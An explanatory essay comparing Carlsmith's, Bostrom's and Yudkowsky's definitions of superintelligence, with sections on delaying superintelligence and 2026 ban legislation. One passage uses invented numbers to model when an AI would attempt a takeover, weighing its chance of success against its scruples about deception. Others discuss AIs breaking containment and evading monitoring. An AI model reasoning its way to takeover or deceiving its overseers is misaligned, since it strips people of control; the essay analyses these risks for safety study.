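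Early results don't settle this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of alignment failure that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated audits. According to its discussion section, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The human comparison group was 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure, who may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. An alignment MVP has to match the strongest researchers, including on open-ended work.

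These problems make a lower bar less attractive, since people would still have difficulty trusting research they can't fully check. They also affect Carlsmith's argument against a higher bar, because people would have to trust a minimal superintelligence's advice about what to build next.

### Avoiding superintelligence for now

How much people lose by stopping short of superintelligence depends on what they want from it. They might lose little where slow experiments limit progress, as in the search for a cancer cure. Carlsmith compares relying on weaker AIs in such cases to using a smaller AI model for a task that doesn't need a larger one. If many of the benefits were like this, people could achieve a victory while avoiding the problem. Alignment research may be different, since much of it takes place on computers, where experiments can be faster. Superintelligent help could therefore matter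 more for the transition benefits than for medicine.

In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith describes avoiding and handling the problem as most naturally "way-stations" towards solving it. A permanent ban on superintelligence would need permanent enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and possibly dangerous. If people also had to give up the main benefits forever, he thinks the loss could be catastrophic. He writes that deciding never to develop superintelligence "would be a serious mistake" and doubts that people could keep to such a decision.

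Carlsmith does favor delay. In an idealized world where everyone could slow down and start again at sensible times, he thinks people would hold back superintelligence for several years while they learned how to make it safe. He supports this with a rough calculation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

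Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. This is an intuition, because nobody knows how fast a pause would reduce the risk, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Other dangers could also grow in the meantime, for example if weaker AIs made it easier to create biological weapons.

In the real world, Carlsmith is much less sure that countries would agree to stop or keep their word, and the pauses he considers feasible are short. If the alignment problem is hard, human researchers would probably need far longer than a few years to solve it alone. He expects it would take more than a decade to use biology to make humans intelligent enough to do the research. He therefore wants any pause to leave room for AIs to do alignment research, which means relying on AIs below his bar to prepare for those above it.

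## How it differs from Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for a mind far better than humans at nearly everything, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar well outside philosophy. His definition and Carlsmith's give the same result for most of the AIs that people worry about, but different results for minds that aren't AIs and possibly for AIs whose only great advantage is speed.

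### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He did not specify what the intellect was made of or whether it was conscious. It could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In an *FAQ* posted to a mailing list in August 1998, he also allowed for a human brain with extra circuitry.

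Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't consider them intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, he pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In chapter 2 of the 2014 book, his tentative definition covers any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz doesn't qualify, because it beats humans only at chess. Taken literally, "humans" is a weaker comparison than "the best human brains", since an AI could greatly exceed most people at chess and still lose to a grandmaster. Bostrom probably didn't mean to lower the bar, because at the start of chapter 3 he again compares superintelligences with the best current human minds. He then describes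 three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

The quality form is the hardest to picture. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which extra speed wouldn't close. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster presumably still wouldn't learn calculus. In his mailing-list text, he mentions a related distinction between "weak" and "strong" superintelligence. The weak kind usually means a human-like mind that runs faster, and the strong kind usually means one that is also smarter in ways that speed can't provide.

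Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence seems to reverse what he wrote about companies in 1998, but he sets the standard so high that no existing organisation meets it. He illustrates the scale with a planet that has a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the other two, so in the long run it may not matter much which comes first. The three forms have since become standard vocabulary. The topic page *Superintelligence* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists all three and allows for superintelligent beings created by genetic engineering.

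### The wording compared

| | Bostrom (2014) | Carlsmith (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | Any intellect, whether artificial, biological or collective | AI only |
| Compared with | Humans (in chapter 3, the best current human minds) | Any expert human, task by task |
| Margin | "Greatly exceeds" | "Way better" |
| Range | Virtually all domains of interest | Basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible |
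| Name for the lowest level that counts | None | Minimal superintelligence |
| Agency | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition, but added in "superintelligent AI agents" |

The margins are about the same, and neither philosopher puts a number on his.

The two definitions also exclude different tasks. Bostrom's "of interest" excludes tasks that nobody cares about, while Carlsmith's "where such superiority is possible" excludes tasks where experts are already close to the best possible performance. Proofreading matters to publishers, so it might count for Bostrom even though nothing could be far better at it than a very good proofreader. If it does count, a superintelligence that is only slightly better at proofreading can still meet his definition, but only because of the word "virtually". Carlsmith's wording explicitly excludes such tasks.

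The two definitions are similar on agency. Much of Bostrom's book is about superintelligences that pursue goals, but he also counts "oracles", which only answer questions, as superintelligent. Carlsmith's definition would include a good enough oracle too.

### Cases where the verdicts differ

Carlsmith's definition covers only AIs. Bostrom's would also cover a person whom surgery or genetic engineering had made far better than every expert at nearly everything, and several of the routes to superintelligence in his book start from human brains. Carlsmith lists human enhancement among the ways to get the benefits of superintelligent AI without building it.

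Neither Bostrom nor Carlsmith would count a faithful emulation of an ordinary brain, running at ordinary speed, as a superintelligence. If it ran fast enough, Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence, but Carlsmith would still class it as human rather than AI. He adds that people should adjust how much they trust an emulation as it becomes more capable, and that emulations could create risks of their own. It isn't clear how much engineers could alter an emulation before he would call it an AI.

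This difference is partly a choice of labels, but it affects what people can say they have achieved. If an emulated physicist did all the work people wanted from superintelligent AI, and nobody lost control, Bostrom would say superintelligence had arrived. In Carlsmith's terms, people would have won a victory while avoiding the alignment problem.

A large group of humans could in principle be a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it is never a superintelligent AI under Carlsmith's, however well it works together. The definitions are closer on a group made up entirely of AIs, but they can still disagree even if the group counts as one AI. Carlsmith's bar includes tasks that the group can't divide up, whereas Bostrom's collective form requires only "many very general domains". A society of AIs that transformed science and engineering but was weak at most tasks it couldn't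 divide up might meet Bostrom's definition but not Carlsmith's.

The most difficult case is an AI with the abilities of a very good human mind that runs a million times faster. It would do a thousand years of thinking in about 8.8 hours. Bostrom would count it as a speed superintelligence, even if it never had an idea that a human couldn't have had.

Carlsmith's wording doesn't settle whether a human-level AI running a million times faster than a human would qualify. He lists fast AI agents that are only somewhat better than humans as an alternative to superintelligence, which suggests that it wouldn't. But he doesn't say how fast those agents are, and he may have meant something closer to a hundred times human speed than a million.

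If he is judging the quality of the finished work, as his tic-tac-toe example suggests, speed can still help by giving the AI more time to improve it. A proof or computer program that took a thousand years of careful thought could easily be far better than anything an expert produces in a day. Extra time would help less with problems that need an insight no human mind could reach, and with laboratory science, since a one-day experiment would seem to this AI to take more than 2,700 years.

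So the AI would probably be far better than experts at a great many tasks, but perhaps not at basically all of them. If it doesn't count as a full-blown superintelligence, people who had built a million copies of it would still be "avoiding" the alignment problem, even though the copies might be about as hard to control as a superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, on a LessWrong reference page, refers to domains, as Bostrom's does, and explicitly addresses tasks where nothing can do much better than a human, as Carlsmith's does. The page also includes a much older definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

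Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a machine that is either "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) or "optimal" (impossible to improve on) in every cognitive domain. He and Carlsmith both use tic-tac-toe as an example, but Carlsmith says the game doesn't count, whereas Yudkowsky says the AI must play it perfectly.

In the earlier worked example with four invented tasks, the AI met Carlsmith's definition once the required margin rose to 55 points, because designing experiments no longer counted. Under Yudkowsky's wording, that task still counts. Nobody can beat the expert by 55 points on it, so the AI would need a perfect 100, and it fails because it scores only 75. Raising the margin can therefore never make Yudkowsky's definition easier to meet.

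Yudkowsky's definition has the disadvantage of being very strict. It covers "all" domains, without Carlsmith's "basically" or Bostrom's "virtually", so an AI that scored 98 at proofreading, against 96 for the best expert, would fail because it was neither perfect nor far ahead. Such a small imperfection in proofreading would be an odd reason to deny that an AI was superintelligent.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence which badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, since the rules only limit its moves within the game. This is also a problem for Carlsmith's exception, because whether vast superiority is possible depends on how narrowly someone describes the task. An AI that can't be better at playing tic-tac-toe might still be far better at getting the prize.

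Besides high scores, he also expects a superintelligence's estimates to be at least good enough that no human or human group can predict which way they are wrong. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but nobody should be able to predict that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen is light. If people could spot an error like that, the AI could have spotted and corrected it too. Similarly, if a human can think of a strategy that would serve the AI's goals better than another, the AI probably won't follow the worse one.

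Yudkowsky's standard also compares the AI with groups, whereas Carlsmith's "any expert human" seems to compare it with one person at a time. An AI might be a far better engineer than any individual and still make design mistakes that a good engineering firm would notice. That AI could meet Carlsmith's definition but would fall short of Yudkowsky's standard.

He also links capability to agency more closely than Carlsmith does. On LessWrong, he writes that calling something superintelligent usually implies that it has all the properties of an advanced agent. But he warns against using the word to explain when a danger begins, because he expects many alignment problems to appear before an AI is superintelligent. Carlsmith's separate conditions for agency help distinguish problems that come from planning and long-term goals from problems that come from extreme ability.

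### What each definition is for

Bostrom's 1998 paper is a forecast, so it needed only a rough definition of superintelligence. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he based much of his case on computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get an upper estimate for the brain of roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A method based on the retina gave only 10<sup>14</sup>. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024.

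Bostrom's book surveys how superintelligence might come about, what it could do and why it might be dangerous, so it makes sense for his definition to include anything that might overtake humans. Carlsmith has the narrower purpose of setting a target for technical work on AI. Methods for shaping a trained model's motivations may be of little use with an enhanced person, so a definition that included both AIs and enhanced people would make the target less clear.

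The two definitions also differ in what they assume about power. Bostrom discusses whether the first superintelligence would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This advantage isn't part of Bostrom's definition, but Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk focuses on a superintelligence with such an advantage, and often on one that could take over very easily and in many ways.

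Such an advantage makes it simpler to predict what the AI will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values continuing its assigned work at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 50, so the AI keeps working. At 99%, an attempt is worth 99, so the AI tries. If the AI also dislikes deceiving people, and the plan involves enough deception to subtract 45 points, the attempt is worth 54 and the AI keeps working. But an AI with many routes to power may find one that subtracts only 10 points, in which case the attempt is worth 89 and the AI tries.

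An AI that can take over easily and in many ways has little reason to fear failure, and its scruples about particular methods matter less. Its choice then depends mainly on whether it prefers what a takeover would bring to the best alternative. If the AI can't take over so easily, people also have to consider its fear of failure and its scruples, which gives them more ways to make good behavior the better choice for it.

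Carlsmith doesn't assume that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage, though he finds this "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities rise extremely fast. He guesses that a minimal superintelligence could easily break today's containment, but the world will have changed by the time one exists. Somewhat weaker AIs will have been improving security and testing the monitoring, and they may help watch the new AI. Rival projects will probably have powerful systems as well.

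This is only partly reassuring, because those other AIs could also go rogue, together or separately. Carlsmith expects it to be much harder to avoid what he calls "global vulnerability", in which humans keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because active efforts to block them succeed. His definition leaves all of this open because it describes how well an AI thinks, and whether that gives the AI a decisive advantage depends on how well defended the world is.

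### In public statements and law

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, uses a definition close to both philosophers' own. The organisers describe superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which keeps the large margin and the wide range. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support, a demand that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted in a draft bill on data centers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, keeps the range but drops the margin. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, an AI counts if it beats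 human performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set an even lower bar, requiring an AI only to "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The disempowerment test resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and Carlsmith's 2021 concern with tasks that bring power, and it could cover an AI that was very bad at other tasks, such as writing novels. The bill also bans AIs with any one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can already automate research, so a critic argues in Reason's *Bernie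 Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built, none of which comes close to Carlsmith's bar.
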